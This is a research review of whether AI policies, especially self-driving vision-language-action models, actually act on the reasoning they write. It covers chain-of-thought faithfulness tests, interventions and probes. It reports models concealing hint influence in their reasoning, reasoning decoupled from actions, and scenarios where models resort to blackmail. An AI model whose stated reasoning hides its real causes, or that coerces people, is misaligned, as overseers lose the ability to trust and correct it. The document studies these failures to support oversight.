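Suppose the language model wrongly assigns a probability of 0.1 to braking at the crosswalk and 0.9 to driving on, while braking earns one more unit of reward. The policy then brakes with probability 0.23 when $\lambda = 1$ and 0.86 when $\lambda = 0.25$. If the language model had assigned braking a probability of exactly zero, the policy would never brake, however large the reward.

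Zhang, Zheng and colleagues find that a prior close to the best policy greatly reduces the data needed for learning, and that their method can still find the best policy when the prior is poor. Their experiments used a simplified version that searches among GPT-3's suggested next steps and scores where they lead. It completed 97% of 134 household tasks in a text simulator, compared with 92.5% for the best earlier method. In one example, GPT-3 suggested taking a towel when the task called for a cloth, and the search corrected the mistake. The simplified version did not train a policy from rewards, so these results are weak evidence about how a trained policy responds to bad advice.

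The weight can also depend on how confident the language model is. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, mix the two sets of action probabilities at each step:

$$P(a) = (1 - H)\,P_{\text{LLM}}(a) + H\,P_{\text{agent}}(a).$$

$H$ is the entropy of the language model's advice, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the actions, from 0 (certain) to 1 (no preference). It is estimated with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same prompt through the model several times, switching off a random tenth of its neurons each time, and averages the resulting probabilities. If the runs disagree, the average is more spread out and $H$ is higher.

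The adviser is BERT, a small language model fine-tuned to predict the best action on a grid where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It writes no reasoning. The agent's total reward over training (the area under its reward curve) was 4,319 with this method, 2,978 when the adviser's weight simply faded from 1 to 0 during training, and 938 without advice. With the same adviser but no Monte Carlo dropout, the total was 4,240, so the repeated runs added less than 2%. All these results come from a single random seed.

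The mixing rule works badly when the advice is wrong but confident. In one case that the researchers show, the adviser without dropout told the agent to walk into a wall, with an entropy of only 0.23. Suppose it gave that move a probability of 0.92, and the agent's own policy gave it 0.10. The agent would then walk into the wall with probability

$$0.77 \times 0.92 + 0.23 \times 0.10 \approx 0.73.$$

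In another case, the adviser with dropout gave a wrong turn a probability of 0.62, with an entropy of 0.67. Mixed with the same agent's policy, that turn would have a probability of about 0.27. More training can't fix the first case, because the weight depends only on the adviser's confidence. Even if the agent's own policy never chose the wall, the mixture would still choose it 71% of the time. With Monte Carlo dropout, entropy exceeded 0.5 for 80% of the wrong advice, so about 20% of it still got at least half the weight.

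Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026) extended the method in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. Compared with using an uncalibrated adviser, their version raised success from 94.0% to 99.9% on a 4×4 grid and from 72.3% to 99.7% on an 8×8 grid. The 8×8 result is more informative because they had fine-tuned the adviser on an 8×4 grid. But the adviser matched the best action in 99.17% of the states used to check it, so the policy had little wrong advice to handle. They too used one seed.

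*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, September 2026) tested less reliable advice, with two small Qwen2.5 models advising a BabyAI agent over 20 seeds. Asking for advice at every step did significantly worse than never asking, because the models' wrong actions kept overriding a policy that was improving by itself. Asking whenever the policy was uncertain also did worse than never asking, because the policy counted as uncertain almost everywhere.

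The paper's own method predicts what the adviser might answer and queries it only when the answer is likely to be useful enough to justify the call. It made about 80 calls instead of 3,400 and raised the return by about 0.03 on one task, with no measurable effect on the other. Making the same number of calls early in training worked just as well, so the benefit came from making fewer calls rather than from choosing the right moments.

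### When the hints get worse after training

A policy learns how reliable its hints were during training, and it normally keeps that estimate afterwards. Suppose that in scenes like the crosswalk, braking is right 60% of the time, and that the hints in training are right 90% of the time. When a hint says to drive on, the probability that braking is right falls to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} \approx 0.14,$$

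so the policy learns to drive on. Now suppose that after deployment the hints become no better than a coin toss, perhaps because of a new camera or an update to the language model. Braking is then right in 60% of the scenes where the hint says to drive on, but the policy still drives on. If the hints had been that bad in training, the policy would have learned to ignore them. Weighting by entropy helps only if the language model becomes less confident as it becomes less accurate.

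Trading offers a possible real-data example. In *When Valid Signals Fail*, Yang (2026) had a language model read each day's news about a stock, write one sentence of reasoning and then fill in scores such as sentiment and importance. A PPO policy trained on data from 2023 and 2024 received the scores but not the sentence. In the first half of 2025, when tariffs disrupted the market, this policy had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of −0.411, compared with 0.010 for a policy that saw only price data. In the calmer second half, the policy with the scores did better, at 1.001 against 0.809.

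Yang concludes that valid signals can fail when conditions change. However, none of the differences is statistically significant with five seeds, and the signals may not have been very valid to begin with. The evidence that individual scores predicted returns comes from the training years. In February 2025, a month not used to select the prompt, the chosen prompt's sentiment scores had a slightly negative relationship with later returns.

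Phasing out hints during training can keep a policy from depending on them later. In Nourzad and Joe-Wong's *MIRA* (2026), a language model suggests subgoals and short action sequences, which the system stores alongside the agent's own best attempts. Actions that resemble the stored ones get a bonus in the policy update, and the bonus shrinks towards zero as training goes on. Late in training, the researchers turned off the filter for low-confidence suggestions and switched to a language model that gave worse advice on their task. Learning slowed and the final return dropped slightly, but the policy didn't collapse.

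The choice of language model mattered more when the model was used from the start of training. Gemma 3's suggestions included checking the door after every pickup, and the agent trained on them wasted steps and did poorly. After the bonus fades, a decline in the language model can't harm the policy, but people also can't steer the policy by correcting the text.

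## How is it tested whether the action follows from the text?

Researchers test whether a trained network uses its written reasoning by changing something and measuring the effect on the output. They developed most of these tests on language models that answer multiple-choice questions, where a changed answer is easy to spot.

### Tests from question answering

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers but didn't appear in the written reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

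*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which describes both studies, tested the same kinds of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights. The models' rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depend partly on how acknowledgment is judged. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 hint-influenced answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A failed hint test shows that the written reasoning left out a cause, but the answer may still have come from that reasoning. In one experiment in *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question and pasted longer and longer portions of the reasoning after it. Across 40 questions, the more of this reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The hint had biased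 many small steps in the reasoning, and these steps led the model toward the hinted answer even when the hint was gone.

Researchers have to edit the text to find out whether the answer depends on it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight tasks in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They first cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

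The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In a problem that asked what share of a population owned at least four televisions, they changed a 24% to 20%. The model continued from the wrong number and reached 6%, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%, so on that problem, at least, its answer depended on the text.

Two further tests examined other ways the text might help. Replacing it with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. Paraphrasing it barely changed accuracy, so its exact wording probably did not contain useful hidden information.

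How much the answers depended on the reasoning was largely unrelated to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the reasoning more than they did in any other task except algebra. Dependence also varied with model size. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did. Lanham and colleagues stress that they could not independently observe the model's actual reasoning process. Each test can rule out one way for the text to be unfaithful, but passing all of them would not prove that the text is faithful.

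### Through the text or around it

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the problem as one of two paths. Information can travel from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer, or it can take a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. For a control policy, the prompt becomes the observation $o$ and the answer becomes the action $a$. Faithful text $z$ then has to meet three requirements:

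- Sufficiency: $H(a \mid z)$ is low. Someone who knows the text has little uncertainty left about the action.
- Completeness: $I(o; a \mid z) \approx 0$. Someone who knows the text learns almost nothing more about the action from the observation.
- Necessity: changing $z$ changes $a$.

A policy can meet one requirement and fail another. Text that always agrees with the action is sufficient even if the decoder never uses it. At the crosswalk, "slow down and yield" could be necessary because the car would keep going without it. The text could still be incomplete, because the braking also depends on the 22-metre distance, which only the cameras supply. Necessity is the requirement that matters for steering a car. Completeness matters to an investigator who wants the text to be a full account of what the car did.

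Foutter and colleagues give a stricter definition. They divide the text into steps, which in their driving model are a scene description $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a decision $z_3$. In a faithful policy, each step depends only on the step before it:

$$p(z, a \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1)\; p(z_3 \mid z_2)\; p(a \mid z_3).$$

They then state what must happen when someone overwrites a step. For a text with $K$ steps,

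$$p\big(a \mid do(z_k = z_k'),\, o,\, z_{<k}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{z_{k+1:K} \sim p(\cdot \mid z_k')}\big[\,p(a \mid z_K)\,\big].$$

The $do$ means that a researcher sets step $k$ by hand instead of letting the model write it. The right-hand side averages the actions that result when the model rewrites all the later steps. The equation therefore requires a changed step to affect the action only through the steps that follow it. If a researcher overwrites the decision "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, whatever the images show.

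This gives two predictions for the crosswalk. Suppose a researcher changes the scene description to "the road is clear" and lets the model rewrite the rest. If the new decision is to keep going, the car should keep going. If the researcher instead holds the decision fixed at "yield", the action should not change, because the decision already determines it.

Hardly any practical system could pass this test in full, because the last factor, $p(a \mid z_3)$, doesn't contain $o$, and decoders normally rely on the camera images for details such as distance. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and say that checking it by intervention is generally impractical during training. The test works better as an ideal for measuring how much the action depends on information that bypasses the text.

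### Why consistency is necessary but not sufficient

Because interventions are hard to build into training, Foutter and colleagues look for something they can check without them. They choose five pairs: the scene and its description, the description and the justification, the justification and the decision, the decision and the trajectory, and the justification and the trajectory. For each pair $(u, v)$, a judge gives $R(u,v) = 1$ if the two fit together and 0 if they don't. The score for the whole trace is the product

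$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v),$$

so one contradiction brings it to zero.

They prove that if a policy meets their definition of faithfulness and the judge never errs, every trace scores 1. When two steps are adjacent, the policy generated the second from the first alone, so the second follows from the first and the judge accepts the pair. When two steps are further apart, as the justification and the trajectory are, everything that reached the later one passed through the steps between them, so the judge can trace it back and accepts that pair too. The score is the product of the judge's five verdicts, each of which is 1, so the score is 1. So if a judge that never errs finds a contradiction in a trace, the policy that produced the trace isn't faithful.

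The first stage assumes that a decoder that depends only on the decision also reads it correctly. But such a decoder could steer left whenever the text says "right". An intervention would then show perfect dependence, while the judge would find a contradiction every time. The proof therefore needs each step to follow sensibly from the one before, as well as depend on it.

The reverse claim fails even with a perfect judge. A policy can write a description, a justification and a decision that fit together and match its trajectory, even though it computes the trajectory directly from the images. Policy A, which brakes for the pedestrian with probability 0.9 whatever its text says, would usually pass all five checks. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared three driving models and found that ORION's text agreed best with its actions but had no causal effect on them, while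 Alpamayo 1.5's text agreed less well but had a strong effect.

### A set of tests for a control policy

Testing whether the action depends on the text requires an intervention, and the result is harder to interpret for a trajectory than for a multiple-choice answer. Almost any edit moves a trajectory by a few centimetres, so researchers need to know how much movement counts as evidence of dependence. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) assembled a set of tests for this purpose in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They hold the scene, settings and random seed fixed, change one thing, and compute the ADE between the new trajectory and the one the model produced from its own text. The ADE here measures how far the plan moved, not whether it got worse.

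| Change | If the trajectory moves | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Re-insert the model's own text | The insertion procedure or random sampling is disturbing the result | The procedure works, but the role of the text is still unknown |
| Delete the text | The decoder needs something there, though perhaps any text would do | The decoder can manage without text in this scene |
| Replace it with filler of the same length | The decoder needs real words, or the filler has confused it | The content probably has no effect here |
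| Paraphrase it | The decoder reacts to wording | Wording alone has little effect |
| Reverse the decision | The decision steers the car, if the movement exceeds the paraphrase effect | The decoder ignores the decision, or the images outweigh it |
| Swap in a decision from another scene | As for a reversal, but with words that a model really wrote | As for a reversal, or the text is too out of place to have its usual effect |
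| Remove the cited object from the images | The object affected the action, either through the text or directly | The object had no effect, or something else calls for the same action |
| Blank the cameras | The movement gives a scale for judging the other effects | The model is driving on other inputs, such as its recent speed |

Manalu and colleagues reverse decisions in two ways. One uses a language model to rewrite the sentence, so that "nudge left" around a truck on the right becomes "nudge right" around a truck on the left. The other uses a fixed template to negate the sentence, turning "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" into a statement that the path is clear and the car should proceed. A second language model then checks that the new sentence gives a different speed or direction.

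Both methods change the text in a way that makes it false. If the model detects a pedestrian and brakes even though the altered text describes a clear path, it has failed to follow its text, but braking is the right action. A null result in this test therefore isn't a defect in the driving, but it does mean that a person could not have stopped or redirected the car by editing that sentence.

Removing the images is one way to test whether they outweigh the text. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave two driving models contradictory reasoning for the same scene. The trajectories were almost identical as long as the camera images or the car's recent motion were available. When the images were removed, the text had a small effect in one of the two models. This shows that the text can influence the decoder, but not that it does so in normal driving, when the images are available.

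Removing an object from camera images takes more work than editing a sentence. Manalu and colleagues find the object that the model's reasoning cites, outline it in every frame and camera view, and have an image editor fill in the background. The editor must also erase shadows and reflections, because the red glow of a tail light would reveal the removed car. Five people rated the output of three image editors, and the best averaged 4.61 out of 5. The driving model then writes new reasoning and a new trajectory from the edited images.

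This test changes both the text and the images, so it can't show which of them affected the trajectory. A researcher could separate their effects by pairing the original text with the edited images. If the car still brakes for a pedestrian who appears only in the text, the text is causing it to brake.

Tests on robot arms need an extra precaution because the control policy receives two kinds of text, the operator's instruction and the model's own reasoning. In the model that Trinh and colleagues studied, both reach the action decoder together, so the researchers edit one while holding the other fixed. That model also writes new reasoning every ten steps, so an edit made only once would soon be replaced.

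The direction of the movement also matters, but ADE doesn't record it. If changing "yield" to "accelerate" moves the trajectory by half a metre, the car may have sped up or braked harder. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) checked the direction on a robot arm and found that edits to the text did not move the action in the intended direction.

Replacing the text in one trained model separates the effect of the text from the effect of the training. Some groups have avoided such interventions by comparing how well two models act, one trained with reasoning and one without. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) points out that this comparison can't separate the two effects, since practice at writing about scenes could improve the whole network even if the words it later writes don't affect its actions. The paper also tests text that is plausible but reaches the wrong conclusion, to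 check that the model isn't just copying a phrase such as "turn right".

### Subtracting the effect of wording

To isolate meaning, Manalu and colleagues subtract the effect of a paraphrase in the same scene. If $d_T(s)$ is how far edit $T$ moves the trajectory in scene $s$, the effect of the changed meaning is

$$\Delta_T(s) = d_T(s) - d_{\text{paraphrase}}(s).$$

Here is an invented example with three scenes, in metres of ADE:

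| Scene | Decision reversed | Paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Parked van | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Red light | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Reversing the decision in the text moved the trajectory by 0.6 metres on average, but any rewording that kept the decision would have moved it half as far, which leaves a corrected effect of 0.3 metres. At the parked van, the paraphrase moved the trajectory further than the reversal did, so that scene provides no evidence that the decision mattered. If blanking the cameras moves the same model's trajectory by 3 metres, the corrected effect is 10% of the camera effect, compared with 20% without the correction.

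The subtraction is only approximate, because shifts in different directions don't add like plain numbers. Suppose new wording moves the path 0.3 metres sideways and new meaning moves it 0.4 metres forward. The total movement is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$ metres, and subtracting the paraphrase's 0.3 metres leaves 0.2 metres, half the true effect of the meaning.

The camera scale also has a weakness. If a model relies mostly on its recent speed, blanking the cameras barely changes its driving, so even a slight effect of the text looks large in comparison. It is safer to read the percentage alongside the distance in metres.

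### Text that the model would not have written

An edit can also fail because the new sentence doesn't fit where the researcher put it. Macar and colleagues tested this in scenarios where language models sometimes resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. They inserted sentences expressing, say, doubt or an ethical concern, and let the model continue writing. Sentences written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in another context had average effects near zero. The researchers then had the model generate many possible next sentences at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing.

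The models often ignored or soon overwrote an inserted sentence that didn't fit. They also tended to bring back deleted ideas, so removing a sentence once was not enough to remove its content. A decision swapped in from another driving scene is also inserted text that doesn't fit, so a small effect from it is weak evidence that the model's own text has no effect.

In a different setting, transplanted text had a large effect. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a grid world where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers gave the model the map from one decision and part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move, then made it choose a move immediately. On average, it gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that had followed the transplanted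 reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on that map.

A second experiment added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that move when its probability for the move it would otherwise have made was below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases, so little of the effect came from merely adding words.

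The two studies differed in their models, their tasks, and what happened after the edit. Macar and colleagues let the model keep writing, which gave it a chance to recover, while Okcu and colleagues forced an immediate choice. A driving model that writes one sentence and then outputs a trajectory is closer to the Okcu setup, while an agent that reasons for several pages is closer to the Macar setup.

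Okcu and colleagues also found that the result depends on where a researcher cuts the text. They asked the model for a move at many points in its reasoning, and its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the model announced a choice in the text, it did so a median of 523 tokens after its preference had settled. A researcher who deleted the second half would usually see no change in the action, and might wrongly conclude that the first half didn't matter either.

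### How the tests can mislead: Why2Speak

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) applies several standard tests to an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right about 13% of the time. A driving policy faces a similar imbalance, since at most moments the right action is to carry on.

They used Qwen3-8B, a model that can either write reasoning first or decide directly. They scored it by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for speaking and for staying silent, so a policy can't do well by always choosing the commoner action. (F1 combines how often a choice is right with how many of the right occasions the policy catches.) On 400 decision points, the results were:

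| Policy | Macro-F1 | Spoke when it should have been silent | Silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, direct | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original model, with reasoning | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Trained to decide directly | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| The same trained model, with reasoning | 0.367 | 62.4% | 23.7% |

The best policy, which scores 0.620, acts directly and writes no reasoning for a reader to inspect. The reasoning policy scores 0.536 and misses more than half of the moments when it should speak. The gap isn't due to reasoning alone, since only the direct policy had learned from labelled decisions. But reinforcement learning on the reasoning policy did not close it, with scores of 0.520 and 0.549 under two different rewards.

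One common test measures how much each step of the reasoning raises the probability of the final decision. Here it showed no contribution, because the model gave its decision a probability near one whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted. Such a measure can easily miss an effect when the probability is already so high. If the text raises the probability of braking from 0.99 to 0.999, the odds become about ten times higher, but the probability rises by only 0.009.

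Jia and colleagues had similar trouble with measures that compare a model's answer probabilities with and without part of its input. One measure, meant to show how much a model needs its reasoning, ranked two models in the wrong order. It gave a lower score to the model that acknowledged hints 89.4% of the time than to the one that acknowledged them 54.3% of the time. Another measure varied with how certain the model was of its answer. Gradient-based measures, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token, ranked the two models correctly.

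#### Looking for the decision inside the network

Mendi and Bent also used probes, small classifiers that try to predict the decision from the network's internal activity. If a probe can predict the decision before the model has written anything, the reasoning may be a justification after the fact. Because a probe that always predicts silence is right about 87% of the time, they measured performance with AUROC rather than accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random case of speaking than to a random case of silence, and 0.5 is chance.

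Before the reasoning, the probe scored 0.664, while a classifier given only the words of the conversation, and nothing from inside the network, scored 0.631. Most of the signal was therefore in the input, so the probe's score is little evidence of an early decision. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976. For the model trained to decide directly, it scored 0.997 before the model wrote any text.

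Many of the silent examples came from ordinary dialogue, while the speaking examples came from constructed scenarios, so a probe could have learned to tell the sources apart. The researchers therefore tested the probe within each kind of scenario. They also chose which layer to probe without using the test data, since picking the layer that scored best on that data would have inflated the score.

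The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the reasoning and rose only at the end. This suggests that the model decided while it was writing, although the late rise may partly come from the probe detecting a conclusion the model had just written. The evidence is weaker for full conversations than for the shortened ones used in the main test, because in full conversations the probe detected a modest sign of the decision before the reasoning began.

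Mendi and Bent found this read-back problem when they probed for the model's reason for speaking, such as a factual error that needed correcting. When the reason the model wrote differed from the labelled one, a probe at the end of the text matched the written reason 40% of the time and the labelled one 20% of the time. Probing before the text showed no such preference for the written reason.

#### Cutting the reasoning and rewarding dependence

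When the researchers cut the reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of the decisions changed. When they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed, nearly all of them towards speaking. Disturbing the reasoning in any way pushed the model back towards its direct mode, in which it speaks almost every time, so the first result alone doesn't show that the content of the second half mattered a great deal.

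The difference between the two figures, 12.6 percentage points, is a better measure of how much the content affected the decisions. Keeping half of the real reasoning preserved more of the original decisions than filler did, by a margin far too large to be due to chance. So the text has a real but modest effect, which the simple deletion test overestimated.

They then tried to strengthen the effect by rewarding it. In reinforcement learning, the policy received

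$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,\text{dep}),$$

where $\text{dep}$ is 1 if the decision after the complete reasoning differs from the decision after the reasoning is cut short, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision thus earned 30% more when it depended on the rest of the text.

The bonus didn't work. The gap between filler and half the reasoning was 12.6 points in the original model. It was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points in three training runs with the bonus, and 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points in three runs that rewarded only correct decisions. None of the six runs had a larger gap than the original model. The gap was larger on average with the bonus than without it, but the runs varied too much for three of each to establish a difference.

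The likely reason is that the bonus has the same flaw as the deletion test. A policy can earn it by changing its decision whenever its reasoning is interrupted, regardless of the reasoning's content. At the crosswalk, a car could earn it by braking after any complete paragraph and driving on after any incomplete one.

The training method added a second obstacle. It samples eight attempts at each decision and trains the policy only on differences in their rewards, so when all eight make the same mistake, the policy learns nothing. With the original settings, about 15 of every 16 groups gave no signal. Mendi and Bent changed the settings until only about 3 in 16 gave no signal, but the quality of the decisions levelled off at the same point as before. They suggest basing future rewards on tests that control for content, which here would mean subtracting the effect of the filler before giving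 the bonus.

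## Do self-driving models act on the reasoning they write?

Researchers have edited the reasoning of four driving models, ORION, AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, while keeping the scene the same. The results depend heavily on the model. The meaning of the text has little effect on the planned path in ORION and, for the most part, in AutoVLA. It clearly affects the path in Alpamayo 1.5, though the camera images matter far more.

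### How the text reaches the path

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ORION*, did not want their language model to write out coordinates, because such models are poor at numerical work. ORION instead answers questions in text about what the scene looks like, which objects matter and what the car should do. It then produces a single planning token, whose internal vector $s$ has to summarise both the images and the answers. A separate network, the generative planner, turns that vector into a trajectory:

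$$s = f(o, z), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid s).$$

The planner receives only $s$. Both the text and the images feed into $s$, and training determines how much each contributes, so the text doesn't necessarily control the path.

According to Manalu and colleagues, AutoVLA writes a structured chain of thought and then continues with tokens from a codebook of physical movements, without a separate planner. It generates each movement token the way it generates a word, with all of its earlier text among the inputs.

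The two Alpamayo models write a single sentence, which NVIDIA calls a chain of causation, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." A decoder then uses a method called flow matching to refine random numbers into a planned path in several steps. The decoder draws on the network's stored vectors for both the images and the sentence, so the images can affect the path without going through the sentence.

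*Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning made the model's reasoning and actions 37% more consistent. However, Manalu and colleagues describe the R1 model they tested as trained by imitation alone, so outside tests of R1 probably don't reflect that gain. Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, which Nguyen and colleagues say was meant to make its text and actions consistent.

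### The decoupling hypothesis

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, proposed that driving models hardly use their reasoning when they plan. They built a dataset of about 50,000 real driving scenes, in which GPT-4.1 wrote an explanation for what the human driver did. They then trained copies of one vision-language model on different parts of the data and compared their three-second plans:

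| What the model had in training and testing | Planning score (higher is better) | ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images, recent motion and route | 92.56 | 0.33 m |
| Images, recent motion and route | 92.58 | 0.33 m |
| Recent motion and route only | 92.92 | 0.32 m |
| Reasoning and images only | 54.56 | 2.26 m |

Leaving out the reasoning made no difference to planning, and a model with no view of the road did as well as the others. Removing the car's recent motion and route made planning much worse. Song and colleagues therefore hypothesized that the planner relies on motion and route as a shortcut and that the reasoning is a by-product of training. They call this the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis.

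Manalu and colleagues object that comparing differently trained models can't show whether one model's path depends on its own text. They are right about the table, but their objection doesn't apply to another test by Song and colleagues, who replaced the decision in the model's text with an incompatible one from another scene. The score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. It doesn't measure how far each path moved, but such a small drop makes a large effect unlikely.

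One test falsified the car's history by mirroring its recent sideways movement, so that a car drifting left appeared to have drifted right. In every output inspected by hand, the model's written reasoning still correctly supported the original manoeuvre, but the model planned the opposite one.

The hypothesis is less well supported as a claim about current training methods in general. A blind model can score 92.92 only if most test scenes require little more than continuing the current motion for three seconds. Reasoning can add little in such scenes, however well a planner uses it.

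Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, and the score of the model trained with reasoning fell slightly to 92.25. But they rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and the right output format, none of which requires the path to depend on the text. The result is therefore weak evidence about rewards that do require it, and the hypothesis needs testing on other models. ORION mostly fits it, but Alpamayo 1.5 doesn't.

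### ORION and AutoVLA: agreement without much steering

Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION in CARLA, the driving simulator that produced its training data. Each scenario contained one thing that should affect the car, such as a pedestrian or a red light. Three language models labelled what the text said the car should do, and software compared the labels with the planned speed. ORION's text and plan agreed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5's text and plan agreed less often, and only 13% of the time when the car was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car blocking the lane.

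The group then took a passage that ORION had written while braking and used it to replace ORION's text at every step of another run, on an empty road. The passage shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.429 metres, and a passage with every word replaced by "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres.

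The original passage described a clear road, advised the car to keep following the lane, and did not call for braking. Text that did call for braking should have shortened the plan, but over nine runs, sentences about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light each lengthened it by about 0.2 metres. When the simulated car drove on the resulting plans, it averaged 8.2 m/s with the pedestrian text and 6.5 m/s with its own text.

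So ORION's path depends on features of its text such as length and particular words, rather than on what the text means. Repeating "depicts" three times made the planned path slightly longer, while 150 repetitions made it 3.7 metres shorter. ORION would pass a test that only measured whether new text changes the path, even though nobody could steer the car by correcting its written reasoning.

Manalu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ORION using real footage from 799 scenes in the DriveLM dataset. They tested the other models on 349 events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. The table gives how far the path moved on average, in metres of ADE, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. For scale, the last column gives the movement when the cameras were blanked.

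| Model and footage | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
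| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

When a language model rewrote ORION's decision to mean something different, the path moved no more than it did for a paraphrase. The same kind of rewrite moved AutoVLA's path by 8% to 10% of the camera effect, so meaning has some influence on that model. But deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path more on both datasets. AutoVLA seems to depend more on having text where its reasoning goes than on what that text means.

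### Alpamayo 1.5 responds to meaning

Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its sentence made almost no difference, but changing the decision in the sentence moved the path by 14% to 19% of the camera effect. The model can evidently drive without a sentence, but the content of the sentence affects the plan when there is one, which a test that only deleted text would have missed.

In simulator tests by Nguyen and colleagues, every new sentence of reasoning changed the model's plan in the direction its meaning implied. On an empty city road, giving Alpamayo 1.5 a sentence about a pedestrian blocking the lane reduced the distance it planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 metres. A sentence about a stationary car reduced it by 0.39 metres, and an instruction to accelerate on a clear road increased it by 0.08 metres. Re-inserting the model's own sentence changed nothing. The plan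 changed in the same directions on a suburban road.

These shifts are small, but they can add up because a car replans continually. Inserting the pedestrian sentence at every step reduced the distance the simulated car travelled in 5.9 seconds by 14.9 metres. Inserting the stationary-car sentence reduced it by 20.1 metres. The acceleration sentence had no measurable effect over the same period.

The text seems less able to override the cameras when the obstacle is more prominent. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles on a simulated road and repeatedly inserted a sentence saying the road was clear. Without the false sentence, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four out of four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false sentence had no effect. Four trials per case is very few, but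 the difference between the results for pedestrians and for the stopped car is hard to attribute to chance.

A wrong sentence in the model's reasoning could therefore be most dangerous in cases like the earlier one of the pedestrian waiting at the crosswalk. Nguyen and colleagues see the same trade-off that Trinh and colleagues saw in robots, since a model that follows its text also follows the errors in it.

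### A clear effect can still be small

Nguyen and colleagues report many of their results as Cohen's $d$, which divides the average change by how much the changes vary:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean change}}{\text{standard deviation of the changes}}.$$

The sentence about a stationary car shortened the plan by 0.39 metres in Alpamayo 1.5 and by less than 0.07 metres in Alpamayo-R1. The effect sizes were similar, at −1.04 and −1.08 respectively, and both conventionally count as large. R1's effect size was large despite the tiny change because the change was very regular.

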